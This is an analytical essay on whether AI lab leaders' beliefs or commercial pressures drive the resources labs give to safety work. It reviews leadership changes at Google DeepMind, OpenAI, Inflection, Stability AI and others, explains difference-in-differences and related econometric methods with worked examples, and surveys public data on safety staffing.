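On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over with the lesser title of senior vice president. By then Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June and mid-July release targets, and the lab had lost John Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI.

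Google did not attribute the handover to the delays, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In staff memos published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role, and Hassabis presented the move as his own decision. That may be true, but Pichai also wrote that the company had to accelerate, and an engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to a failing project with a huge reorganisation.

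The date of the change is also unclear. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu, "as they have been for a while", and the same engineer said that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. Comparing the months before and after August would therefore mean comparing two periods in which Kavukcuoglu ran most of the model work.

Three weeks later, news broke that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation. The team assesses the risks of Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported concerns inside Google that the team would lose independence if it sat closer to the company's lobbyists. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI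 safety* also raised concerns about access to the models. However, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), the team's head said the team would keep its headcount and computing power.

If the team for severe risks still has about 50 people, these two groups together shrank from about 140 people at DeepMind to 50, a drop of nearly two-thirds that could have happened without any layoffs. Kavukcuoglu has said far less in public about catastrophe than Hassabis has, but he may not be solely responsible for the change. The transfer involved another division of Google, so it probably needed approval from Pichai, whose own job had not changed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who has worried about advanced AI for decades, still leads the technical safety teams that stayed at DeepMind, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are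 Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026).

Hassabis has also kept speaking publicly. Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* quotes him, as chairman, saying that AI systems "are not healthy yet" and calling for secure places to test them. He gave up day-to-day control of the staff but kept his convictions, much as Ilya Sutskever did when he lost his standing at OpenAI.

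### Inflection AI and Stability AI

Two smaller companies changed chief executives within a week of each other in March 2024, neither in response to a safety dispute. At first, both look like leadership changes in a calm market.

Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, started Inflection AI in 2022 to build a personal assistant. The company raised $1.3 billion in 2023 but earned little and competed with labs that could spend far more on chips. Microsoft then hired Suleyman to run its consumer AI business, along with most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees, and paid the company about $650 million, largely to license its models. Sean White became chief executive and shifted the remaining company to selling to businesses.

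Microsoft's offer caused Inflection's change of leader, so the change was not independent of the business. The offer also removed most of the staff whose allocation a researcher would want to measure. Suleyman's beliefs were well documented, since he had published a book in 2023 about the difficulty of containing AI, while White had no comparable record. But if Inflection did less safety work afterwards, the simplest explanation is that it had stopped trying to build frontier models. Microsoft is not a useful case either, because it created Suleyman's division when it hired him, so there is no earlier period to compare.

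Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, after investors pressed him to go. The company was struggling to pay for its computing power, and several of its leading researchers had just left. Mostaque said he wanted to work on decentralised AI. Two executives replaced him temporarily, and within weeks the company laid off about a tenth of its staff. New investors brought in a permanent chief executive that June.

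Mostaque had signed the March 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months, so his opinions were on record, unlike those of his successors. A company that can't pay its cloud bills will cut almost anything, whoever is in charge. Stability's safety work also mostly concerned the misuse of images rather than loss of control.

### Looking for a calmer year

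No frontier lab has had a calm year since ChatGPT came out, so a better case would have to be older, and there are two candidates.

At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, the vice president of safety and policy, and they founded Anthropic. OpenAI hired Jan Leike to work on alignment weeks later. The market was quieter than it has been at any time since 2022, although OpenAI had begun selling access to its GPT-3 model that June and had licensed it to Microsoft in September. The group left because they disagreed with the company's direction, and they took much of its safety expertise with them. Any drop in OpenAI's safety staff in early 2021 would therefore reflect these departures rather than their successors' beliefs.

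The other candidate is Suleyman's earlier exit from DeepMind, where he had been head of applied AI and had set up the Ethics & Society unit. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had put him on leave in 2019 and taken away most of his management duties after staff complained about his management style. He later apologised. The complaints had nothing to do with sales or competition, and Google-funded DeepMind faced no commercial shock on the scale of those that came later.

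Suleyman's departure from DeepMind can't be used to test the effect of leaders' beliefs, because he did not run the technical safety work, and Hassabis and Legg, who thought seriously about the risks of advanced AI, stayed in charge of the lab. Nobody published the size of the ethics unit before and after he left.

There is no known case of leaders with different beliefs taking over a frontier lab in a calm market while someone was recording the number of safety staff.

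### Leaders who change their minds

Anthropic and Google DeepMind may not be labs where only the market changed, because a leader who stays can still change his mind. If he did, his beliefs could explain the new policy. We can partly check whether this happened using the public statements of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis.

| Date | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | Calls superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence |
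| 2023 | Puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards are not ready | Asks the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Signs the statement on extinction |
| 2025 | Puts the chance that things go very badly at 25% | Tells the Senate that requiring government approval before releases would be "disastrous" |
| Early 2026 | Suggests that no company can slow down alone. Anthropic drops the promise | |
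| September 2026 | Calls for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown | Agrees on the need to "pace the frontier", though he expects companies to pace themselves |

Amodei's estimate of the danger hardly changed, but his view of what a lone pause would achieve did. When Anthropic wrote the first policy, it hoped that other companies and then governments would follow its example, and in 2026 it admitted that governments mostly had not. Semafor reported at the time of the rewrite that Amodei and Hassabis had both recently expressed doubts that one company could slow development without regulators. A leader who is as frightened as before can still change the policy because he has learned something about his rivals. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is consistent with this, since it asks everyone to slow down together.

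Altman's statements changed more. He favoured licences in 2023 and rejected anything like them in 2025. By September 2026 he had moved part of the way back, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But these are opinions about regulation, and someone can fear AI and still think a licensing office would make matters worse. The dates also don't fit the explanation that OpenAI closed its Superalignment team because Altman had changed his mind about the danger of AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, a year before his "disastrous" remark, and he never publicly played down the risk of extinction during the team's ten months.

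Hassabis changed course on military work. DeepMind's founders reportedly made a ban on military uses a condition of the sale to Google in 2014. In February 2025 Hassabis co-signed a post that cited global competition for leadership in AI to explain why Google was dropping its pledge on weapons.

His case is a reminder that a shock can change a leader's beliefs as well as his budget. A chief executive who watches a less careful rival pull ahead may come to sincerely believe that losing is more dangerous than hurrying. That belief is a step between the commercial pressure and the cut, so adjusting for it would hide part of the effect of competition, just as adjusting for Twitter's debt would hide part of the effect of Musk's arrival. Public statements can't fully settle whether a shock changed a leader's beliefs, because a leader who changed his mind for commercial reasons would have a strong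 incentive to present the change as a matter of principle. Private messages from before the shock would be better evidence. The lawsuits against OpenAI have made some such messages public, but they are mostly about trust and money.

### Every transition against the four tests

The table rates the leadership changes described so far on the four tests. It omits Anthropic in 2026 and xAI because their leaders stayed. No change has an unqualified yes in more than two columns, and only Suleyman's departure from DeepMind has an unqualified yes for both the cause of the exit and the state of the market.

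| Transition | Exit unrelated to the business? | Successor's beliefs known to differ? | Calm market? | Safety resources measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: Suleyman loses his management role, 2019 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI: Amodei and colleagues leave, 2020 | No | Unclear | Partly | No |
| Meta: Pesenti leaves, June 2022 | Unclear | No successor | No | No |
| Twitter: Musk replaces Agrawal, October 2022 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
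| Meta: Al-Dahle heads generative AI, February 2023 | No | Unclear | No | Partly |
| Google: Hassabis takes over Brain from Dean, April 2023 | No | Partly | No | No |
| OpenAI: Shear replaces Altman for three days, November 2023 | Mostly | Yes | No | Partly |
| OpenAI: Sutskever loses his role, from November 2023 | Yes | No successor | No | Partly |
| Inflection AI: White replaces Suleyman, March 2024 | No | Unclear | No | No |
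| Stability AI: Mostaque leaves, March 2024 | No | Unclear | No | No |
| OpenAI: Schulman takes over from Leike, May 2024 | No | No | No | Partly |
| OpenAI: Candela replaces Mądry, July 2024 | Unclear | No | No | No |
| OpenAI: Murati and McGrew leave, September 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| OpenAI: Brundage leaves, October 2024 | No | No successor | No | No |
| Meta: Wang takes over from Al-Dahle, mid-2025 | No | Unclear | No | No |
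| Safe Superintelligence: Sutskever replaces Gross, July 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Meta: LeCun leaves, November 2025 | No | Partly | No | No |
| OpenAI: Achiam's Mission Alignment team closes, February 2026 | Unclear | No successor | No | No |
| OpenAI: Altman stops overseeing safety, March 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI: Simo leaves, April to July 2026 | Mostly | No | No | No |
| OpenAI: Glaese takes over safety, July 2026 | No | No | No | No |
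| Google DeepMind: Kavukcuoglu takes over from Hassabis, August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | No | Partly |

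## Comparing several labs over time

None of the 22 leadership changes in the table above isolates the effect of a leader's beliefs. Studying them together might work better, because the obstacles differ from case to case and occur at different times. In 2024, for example, OpenAI lost its safety leaders while Anthropic kept its chief executive and competed for the same chips. Economists call data on several organisations over several periods a panel. The studies of chief executives used panels with hundreds of companies, but fewer than ten labs are near the frontier of AI.

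### The table and the equation

A panel of AI labs would have a row for each lab in each quarter. The example below has three invented labs and two quarters. The leader's concern about AI risk runs from 0 (unconcerned) to 1 (very worried), and the lab's exposure to a commercial shock also runs from 0 to 1.

| Lab | Quarter | Safety share of staff | Leader's concern | Exposure to the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
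| A | 1 | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 6% | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 17% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 4% | 0 | 0 |

A researcher would then fit this equation to the table:

s(i,t) = γ(i) + α(t) + βB(i,t) + δS(i,t) + ε(i,t)

- s(i,t) is the safety share at lab i in quarter t.
- γ(i) is a fixed term for lab i, the same in every quarter.
- α(t) is a fixed term for quarter t, the same for every lab.
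- B(i,t) is the leader's concern, and β is the number of percentage points by which the share rises when concern goes from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes.
- S(i,t) is the lab's exposure to the shock, and δ is the change in the share that comes with full exposure.
- ε(i,t) is whatever remains unexplained.

These numbers are simple enough to solve the equation by subtraction. Lab C had neither a shock nor a new leader, so its fall of 1 point must be the change in α(t), which affected every lab. Lab B had the shock but no new leader and fell by 3 points, so δ is −2. Lab A had the shock and also replaced a worried leader with an unconcerned one. It fell by 4 points, so β is 1.

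### What the fixed terms remove

The lab term, γ(i), removes everything about a lab that stays the same. Anthropic's founders set it up to work on safety, so it may always have had a larger safety share than Meta, and the term removes that gap. It also removes differences in how labs count safety staff, provided each lab's share is always too high or too low by the same number of points. But if Google began to count privacy lawyers as safety staff in the quarter a new leader arrived, the leader would wrongly appear to have expanded the team.

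γ(i) also absorbs the beliefs of any leader who never changes their mind. Lab C's leader has been unconcerned all along, and that may be why its share is so low, but the equation can't separate this from the lab's other permanent features. Anthropic could supply years of data without adding anything directly to the estimate of β, because Dario Amodei's public estimate of the danger has hardly moved.

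The quarter term, α(t), removes whatever affects all the labs alike, such as a worldwide chip shortage. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. If these four labs, which have very different leaders, had also made similar cuts to safety staff in the same quarter, α(t) would absorb most of the change, as it should, because no single leader caused it.

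This also means that the regression can't measure the total effect of the race after ChatGPT on the safety share, which is one of the most important questions. If the race had cut the share by 3 points at every lab, α(t) would absorb the whole drop and δ would be zero. The regression can only show whether more exposed labs cut more. Measuring the total effect would require a frontier lab that wasn't in the race.

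The unexplained part, ε(i,t), tends to persist. If three safety researchers resign in March to start a company, they are still gone in June, so twenty quarters of data from one lab contain far less information than twenty independent observations.

### Scoring beliefs and shocks

Each leader's beliefs need a numerical score that isn't influenced by the lab's budget. Two people could read the leader's testimony, signed statements and earlier writing, score them before seeing any budget or staff figures, and then compare their scores. The head of research should be scored separately, since Bertrand and Schoar found larger differences below the chief executive.

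These scores would be rough. The Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Random errors in scoring people's beliefs push the estimate of β towards zero, so a study could miss a real effect.

Researchers should measure a company's exposure to a shock using facts from before the shock. For the advertising slump, a researcher could multiply the share of a company's 2021 revenue that came from advertising by the later percentage fall in advertising prices. Meta's prices, for example, were 18% lower in July to September 2022 than a year before. Using that figure, a company that got 90% of its revenue from advertising would score about 16, and OpenAI would score zero. Using the revenue each company actually lost would be a mistake, because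 its leader may have caused some of the loss, as when Twitter's advertisers left partly because of Musk.

### Two labs and one shock

The simplest difference-in-differences compares only labs A and B. Lab A fell 4 points and lab B fell 3, a difference of 1 point.

That one-point difference is the leader's effect only if the shock hit both labs equally. If it hit lab A a third harder than lab B, pressure alone would have lowered lab A's safety share by 4 points, and the new leader had no effect. If it hit lab A half as hard as lab B, pressure explains 1.5 points of the drop and the leader explains 2.5. We can't tell which is right from the safety share of two labs in two quarters.

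Comparing teams within each lab would help with this. Suppose both labs also do robotics research, which earns as little as safety research does. Lab A cuts its safety staff by 40% and its robotics staff by 30%, while lab B cuts both by 30%. The 10 percentage point gap at lab A means that something there counted against safety in particular. A harder shock at lab A would not explain that gap if it reduced all unprofitable research to the same degree. This method, which economists call a triple difference, also requires figures for the size of each lab's robotics team.

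If lab A were the only lab, we could not separate the effect of the new leader from that of the shock, because its leader and its exposure changed in the same quarter. The share fell by 4 points, and the equation fits the data perfectly whether the new leader accounts for all 4, the shock accounts for all 4, or each accounts for 2. Another five years of data from lab A would make the estimate of the total fall more precise, but would not help divide it between the two causes unless the lab's leader or its exposure later changed without the other. OpenAI was very close to this situation between November 2023 and May 2024.

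### Staff who move between labs

Suppose lab A has 30 safety staff among 300 employees and lab B has 20 among 200, so safety staff make up 10% of each lab. Lab A gets a new head of research, and three of its safety staff move to lab B.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 30 of 300 (10.0%) | 27 of 297 (9.1%) | −0.9 points |
| Lab B | 20 of 200 (10.0%) | 23 of 203 (11.3%) | +1.3 points |
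| Lab A minus lab B | | | −2.2 points |

Lab A's own share fell by 0.9 points, but the estimate is more than twice as large because the comparison lab gained the people lab A lost. The two labs together still have 50 safety researchers. The 0.9-point fall is the better measure of how lab A treats safety, though a reader interested in how much safety research gets done might conclude that little changed.

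Labs whose leaders stay attract unhappy researchers from other labs, which makes it hard to compare lab A only with labs that hired none of its staff. Anthropic, which has had the same chief executive since it began, would be the natural comparison for OpenAI, but it hired Jan Leike and John Schulman from OpenAI. A study would therefore need to know where each safety researcher came from and went.

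Spillovers can also hide an effect. If a worried new leader raises the safety share of staff at one lab by 2 percentage points, and a rival adds 1 point to avoid looking careless, comparing the two labs gives an estimate of only 1 point. OpenAI imitated a rival in this way when it matched Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators, though that concerned access rather than staff.

### Reactions before the official date

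People inside a lab often know about a leadership change before it happens. Suppose the safety share is 10% in the winter. In the spring, staff hear who their new boss will be, some of them resign, and the share drops to 9%. The new boss arrives in the summer and the share drops to 7%. A researcher who compares spring with summer finds a fall of 2 points, but the leader's total effect was 3 points.

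An earlier starting point avoids this error but brings in other events. Koray Kavukcuoglu was apparently running the Gemini models well before he took over Google DeepMind, but moving the starting point back a year would put it before the release of Gemini 3, when Google's commercial position was quite different.

### Changes at different dates

Leadership changes at AI labs have been spread over several years, which causes a subtler error. In the next example, two labs replace worried leaders with unconcerned ones, and both cut the share going to safety. Lab D's new leader arrives in quarter 2 and cuts it gradually, while Lab E's arrives in quarter 3.

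| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab D, new leader from quarter 2 | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| Lab E, new leader from quarter 3 | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Between quarters 1 and 2, lab D's safety share fell by 1 point and lab E's stayed level, which gives a correct estimate of −1 for the effect of lab D's new leader. Between quarters 2 and 3, lab E's share fell by 1 point and lab D's by 3. With lab D as the comparison, lab E's new leader seems to have raised the safety share by 2 points. A regression with lab and quarter terms and a marker for the new leaders averages the −1 and the +2 to get +0.5, a rise, even though both leaders cut the safety share.

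*Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) proves that when units change at different dates, the usual regression gives a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods. This average can be read as a causal effect only if the groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends and the effect stays constant over time. Safety staffing probably breaks the second condition, because a new leader's effect on a team builds up slowly. *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2019), a plain guide to the proof, explains that every unit is part of the control group in some of the comparisons.

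The weights can also distort the result. In a panel of sixteen quarters, a change in the middle counts for more than one near the end because it leaves many quarters on both sides to compare, so Kavukcuoglu's appointment would have little effect on the result.

*Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) also argues that the usual regression is not readily interpretable when the dates are staggered and the effects vary. In *Two-Stage Differences in Differences*, Gardner, Thakral and colleagues (2024) develop a remedy that first estimates the lab and quarter terms using only observations where the lab has not yet changed its leader, then subtracts those terms from all the data and compares what is left. In the example, this requires a third lab that never changes its leader, because both D and E have changed theirs by quarter 3. If that lab stays at 10%, the method gives effects of −1 and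 −4 for lab D and −1 for lab E, and the correct average of −2.

Labs whose leaders never changed are hard to find. Among the best-known labs, Anthropic comes closest, although it replaced its responsible scaling officer in 2024. It is also the lab that gained staff from the others.

### How little seven labs can prove

Researchers can check whether an estimate could be due to chance by pretending that the change happened at another lab. Suppose one lab in seven changes its leader, and its safety share then falls relative to the other six. A researcher does the calculation seven times, each time treating a different lab as the one that changed. If the lab that actually changed shows the largest fall, the p-value, which is the probability of such a result by luck alone, is 1/7, or about 0.14. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. This test can't produce one with a single changed lab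 among seven, however large the fall.

If leadership changed at only one lab, reaching a p-value of 0.05 would take 20 labs. The Future of Life Institute graded only nine companies, and with nine the smallest possible p-value is 0.11. Two changed labs among seven allow a much smaller p-value than one, because there are 21 possible pairs and the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048. The p-value is that low only if the pair that really changed ranks first of all 21.

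Even 0.14 is too generous, because the calculation assumes that the leadership change was equally likely at every lab, whereas companies are more likely to change leaders after their own setbacks. It also assumes that safety researchers' share of staff is equally stable at every lab, but small labs will often have the largest swings by chance. Two safety researchers resigning lowers the share by 0.9 percentage points at a lab with 20 of them among 200 employees, but by only 0.04 points at a lab with 200 among 4,500.

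*Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, by Conley and Taber, addresses a similar problem. Their 2012 slides use the example of the HOPE scholarship, which a single American state, Georgia, introduced. Adding more states to the comparison doesn't make the estimate for Georgia converge on the true effect, because chance events in Georgia still affect it. But the results of unaffected states show how much chance normally varies, and Conley and Taber use that variation to judge whether Georgia's result is unusual. The method needs a large sample of unaffected groups, which other American states can provide, but six AI labs are too few.

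### Weighted comparisons and bounds

A plain average of the other labs may be a poor comparison for the lab that changed leaders. Synthetic control, a method developed by Alberto Abadie and co-authors, instead weights the other labs so that together they match the changed lab's past. Suppose the changed lab had safety shares of 12% and 10.5% in the two quarters before its new leader arrived. One rival had 6% in both quarters, and another had 14% and then 12%. Weighting the first rival by a quarter and the second by three quarters reproduces the changed lab's 12% and 10.5%. If the rivals then fall to 5% and 10%, the weighted comparison is 8.75%. If the changed lab is at 7%, the estimated effect of the new leader is −1.75 percentage points.

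An exact match is easy to get with only two earlier quarters to fit and several rivals to choose from, so it proves little. A match over twelve quarters would be far more convincing. The weights can't be negative or add up to more than one, so no mixture of other labs can match the lab with the highest safety share. If that lab is Anthropic, the method can't be used on it.

In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, Rambachan and Roth (2023) give a range for the effect based on how far two labs' trends could have drifted apart, rather than assuming that the labs would have moved in parallel. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog explains the idea with a quantity called M, the amount by which the gap between the labs may depart from its earlier trend. A more cautious researcher chooses a larger M and gets a wider range.

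Suppose lab A had been losing half a point a quarter relative to lab B before its leader changed, and a year later it has lost another 4 points. The old trend accounts for 2 of them, so the best guess for the leader's effect is a loss of 2 points. That estimate would change if the trend had steepened or flattened by M points each quarter.

| M, in points per quarter | What the trend could explain | What remains for the leader |
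|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points | 2 points |
| 0.1 | 1 to 3 points | 1 to 3 points |
| 0.2 | 0 to 4 points | 0 to 4 points |

If the trend could easily have bent by 0.2 points a quarter anyway, the data are consistent with the new leader having had no effect. A bend of that size seems quite likely at a lab that has just lost customers to a rival. The range of possible effects also widens quickly with time, because the bends add up. Chip allocations, which change fast, are therefore easier to study this way than headcounts.

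The trend is easier to trust when there are more quarters before the change. Another post on the World Bank blog compares two cases and presents the one with ten earlier periods as preferable, partly because a difference between the groups has more time to appear. Few AI labs go ten quarters between upheavals.

### Public counts of safety staff

Only one public count covers safety staff at several labs. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson could not get figures from the companies, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to investigate. According to her column, republished in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, so its share was above the average if it had fewer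 than about 3,500 employees.

Glass.ai got these numbers by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and people who had reported bugs for a reward, some of whom were presumably not employees. But it will have missed staff whose profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, and none would supply its own.

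The count in Olson's March 2026 column covers a single moment, so it can't show change over time. But LinkedIn profiles usually list start and end dates, so a firm like Glass.ai could probably reconstruct a count for each quarter since 2021. If the firm always finds 60% of a lab's safety staff, and their true share of the lab's staff falls from 10% to 6%, it will record a fall from 6% to 3.6%, which is 2.4 percentage points instead of 4. Both are falls of 40%, so a regression on the logarithm of the share would estimate the proportional change correctly.

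That correction fails when a reorganisation changes how many people the search can find. When Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023, most of its members moved to the generative AI group. If they had updated their job titles, a search of profiles would have shown the team disappearing even though they still worked at Meta.

Other staff figures rest on one person's judgement. The 2024 figures for OpenAI in Goldman's article are Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates the number of people working on AI safety across all organisations. Its author told readers that for non-technical organisations the estimate relied on guesses about what fraction of staff worked on safety. One reader objected that it included Google DeepMind but left out other frontier labs with safety or governance teams, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

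### Papers and job adverts

Publication records go back further than staff counts. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic blog posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. Safety's share of the research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

The safety share of OpenAI's publications rose even though it lost most of its best-known safety leaders in 2024, while Anthropic's share fell even though it kept its leaders. Taken at face value, this contradicts the usual story. The analysis suggests that Anthropic's share may have fallen because the people who build products such as Claude Code began to publish more. Bad publicity after the 2024 resignations could have prompted OpenAI to publish more of the safety work it was already doing.

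The post counts are too small for a quarterly panel. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about one and a half a quarter, so in a typical quarter the safety share would be 0%, 50% or 100%. Anthropic published about four a quarter and DeepMind about nineteen. The analysis also relied on titles, which don't always show whether a paper is about safety.

Job adverts are public and appear every day. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, Epoch AI, 2026) found that in early March 2026 research made up only 12% of Anthropic's open positions and 7% of OpenAI's. The study had no separate category for safety. An undated copy of the job board run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind in AI safety, policy and security combined.

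Job adverts measure a company's hiring plans rather than its current staff. This is a serious problem for a study of leadership changes, because a lab whose safety researchers are resigning in protest may advertise more safety jobs to replace them, so adverts would rise just as the team shrank. Adverts could still be useful alongside a staff count, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings at OpenAI and Anthropic that someone could filter for safety roles.

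### Grades and legal disclosures

The Future of Life Institute's index is the closest thing to an existing panel, since it grades the same companies about twice a year. In the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

| Company | Summer 2026 score (out of 4.3) | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
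| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth during Alexandr Wang's first year. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with rewards for reporting flaws linked to catastrophic risk. Neither requires a larger safety staff, so the rise may not reflect the influence of a worried new research head.

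The grades also partly measure what leaders say. One indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk, and another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A regression of these grades on leaders' stated beliefs would therefore show a link even if beliefs had no effect on resources.

Changes between editions make the grades harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute's (2025) December edition covered eight companies. The next one added Mistral, two indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer. Reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators. The institute also relies mainly on public information, which it can't verify, and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. xAI didn't return the survey, for the first time since the first edition, which may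 partly explain its lower grade.

New laws have not filled the gap yet. The institute gave its reviewers summaries of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as background, and noted that labs had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic's survey answers refer to a compliance framework dated February 2026. These frameworks describe what a lab will assess and who decides, but a lab could publish the same one with 50 safety staff or 500. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* found that companies had become less open about their main models in 2025, after becoming more open the year before.

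| Public source | What it measures | Labs | Points in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass.ai's count in Mint | Safety staff visible online | 4 | 1 |
| Kokotajlo's estimate in Goldman | AGI safety researchers | 1 | 2 |
| Google's reports on its severe-risk team | That team's growth | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic's 2026 measurements | Safety's share of research computing | 1 | 1 |
| *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* | Safety's share of publications | 3 | 3 to 10 years |
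| Denain and Hutcheson | Types of open jobs, without safety | 4 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute | Grades for safety practices | 9 | 4 editions |

No source in the table measures safety staff or computing power at more than one lab on more than one date.

### The smallest dataset worth collecting

A useful panel would need at least seven labs, for example OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and one Chinese company. It should start in 2021, because there has been no calm period since ChatGPT's release. Seven labs over the 24 quarters from 2021 to 2026 make 168 rows, less those from before xAI and Mistral existed. Each row should contain:

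1. the number of safety staff, with work on catastrophic risk separate from work on the harms of current products
2. the number of research staff
3. the computing power that safety research used, and the total for all research
4. the number of safety staff who joined from or left for each of the other labs
5. the size of one other research programme that earns little, such as robotics
6. the scores for leaders' beliefs and for exposure to shocks, which the scorers must fix before seeing the rest

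The comparison can omit payroll, since a few enormous pay packages would outweigh everything else. The labs already hold most of the first five items in their personnel records and computing logs. If they don't want rivals to see this data, they could give it to an auditor who publishes only the shares. The definitions matter more than the number of rows. One person should write them and apply them to every lab, because a company that defines safety for itself can change the definition when it reorganises.

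The number of leadership changes matters even more. At least two of the seven labs must have gained a leader whose beliefs clearly differed from the predecessor's, and some equally exposed labs must have kept the same leader. There may not have been enough such changes. The only one in the earlier table where the beliefs definitely differed is Emmett Shear's three days at OpenAI. Google's 2023 merger is a partial case, and its 2026 handover might become one if Kavukcuoglu's views turn out to be on record, but both happened at the same company. For now, starting to collect the data would be more useful than running the regression, because there would then be a proper record of the quarters before the next change of leader.

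### Results that would favour beliefs or shocks

If commercial shocks drive the share of resources going to safety, that share should fall at every exposed lab, by about the same amount whether or not the leader changed. The fall should begin before any new leader arrives, and the share should recover under the same leader once chips become easier to get.

If leaders' beliefs drive changes in the share of resources that labs give to safety, two labs with similar exposure to a commercial shock should diverge after one of them changes its leader. That lab's safety share should move in the direction the new leader's earlier statements would predict, and the gap should remain after the pressure eases. The most persuasive single result would be a leader worried about AI risk who took over during a shock and raised the safety share while comparable labs were cutting theirs, because commercial pressure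 would have pushed the share down.

Beliefs may also matter only under pressure. The shares might then look like this:

| | Calm quarters | Quarters under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Worried leader | 10% | 8% |
| Unconcerned leader | 10% | 5% |

With equal numbers of rows in each cell, the basic equation would estimate the effect of beliefs as 1.5 points, the average of 0 and 3, which is wrong in both columns. Adding the term κB(i,t)S(i,t) corrects this. The term is zero unless a worried leader is under pressure. In the example, β is 0 and κ is 3. Estimating κ requires data on both worried and unconcerned leaders, in quarters with and without pressure, which is another reason to start before ChatGPT's release.

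With seven labs, a result close to zero would be hard to interpret, because the plausible range around it could easily run from a cut of 4 percentage points to a rise of 4. By Glass.ai's count, the average safety share at the four leading labs is about 3.4%, so that range would include both a leader closing the whole safety team and a leader doubling it.
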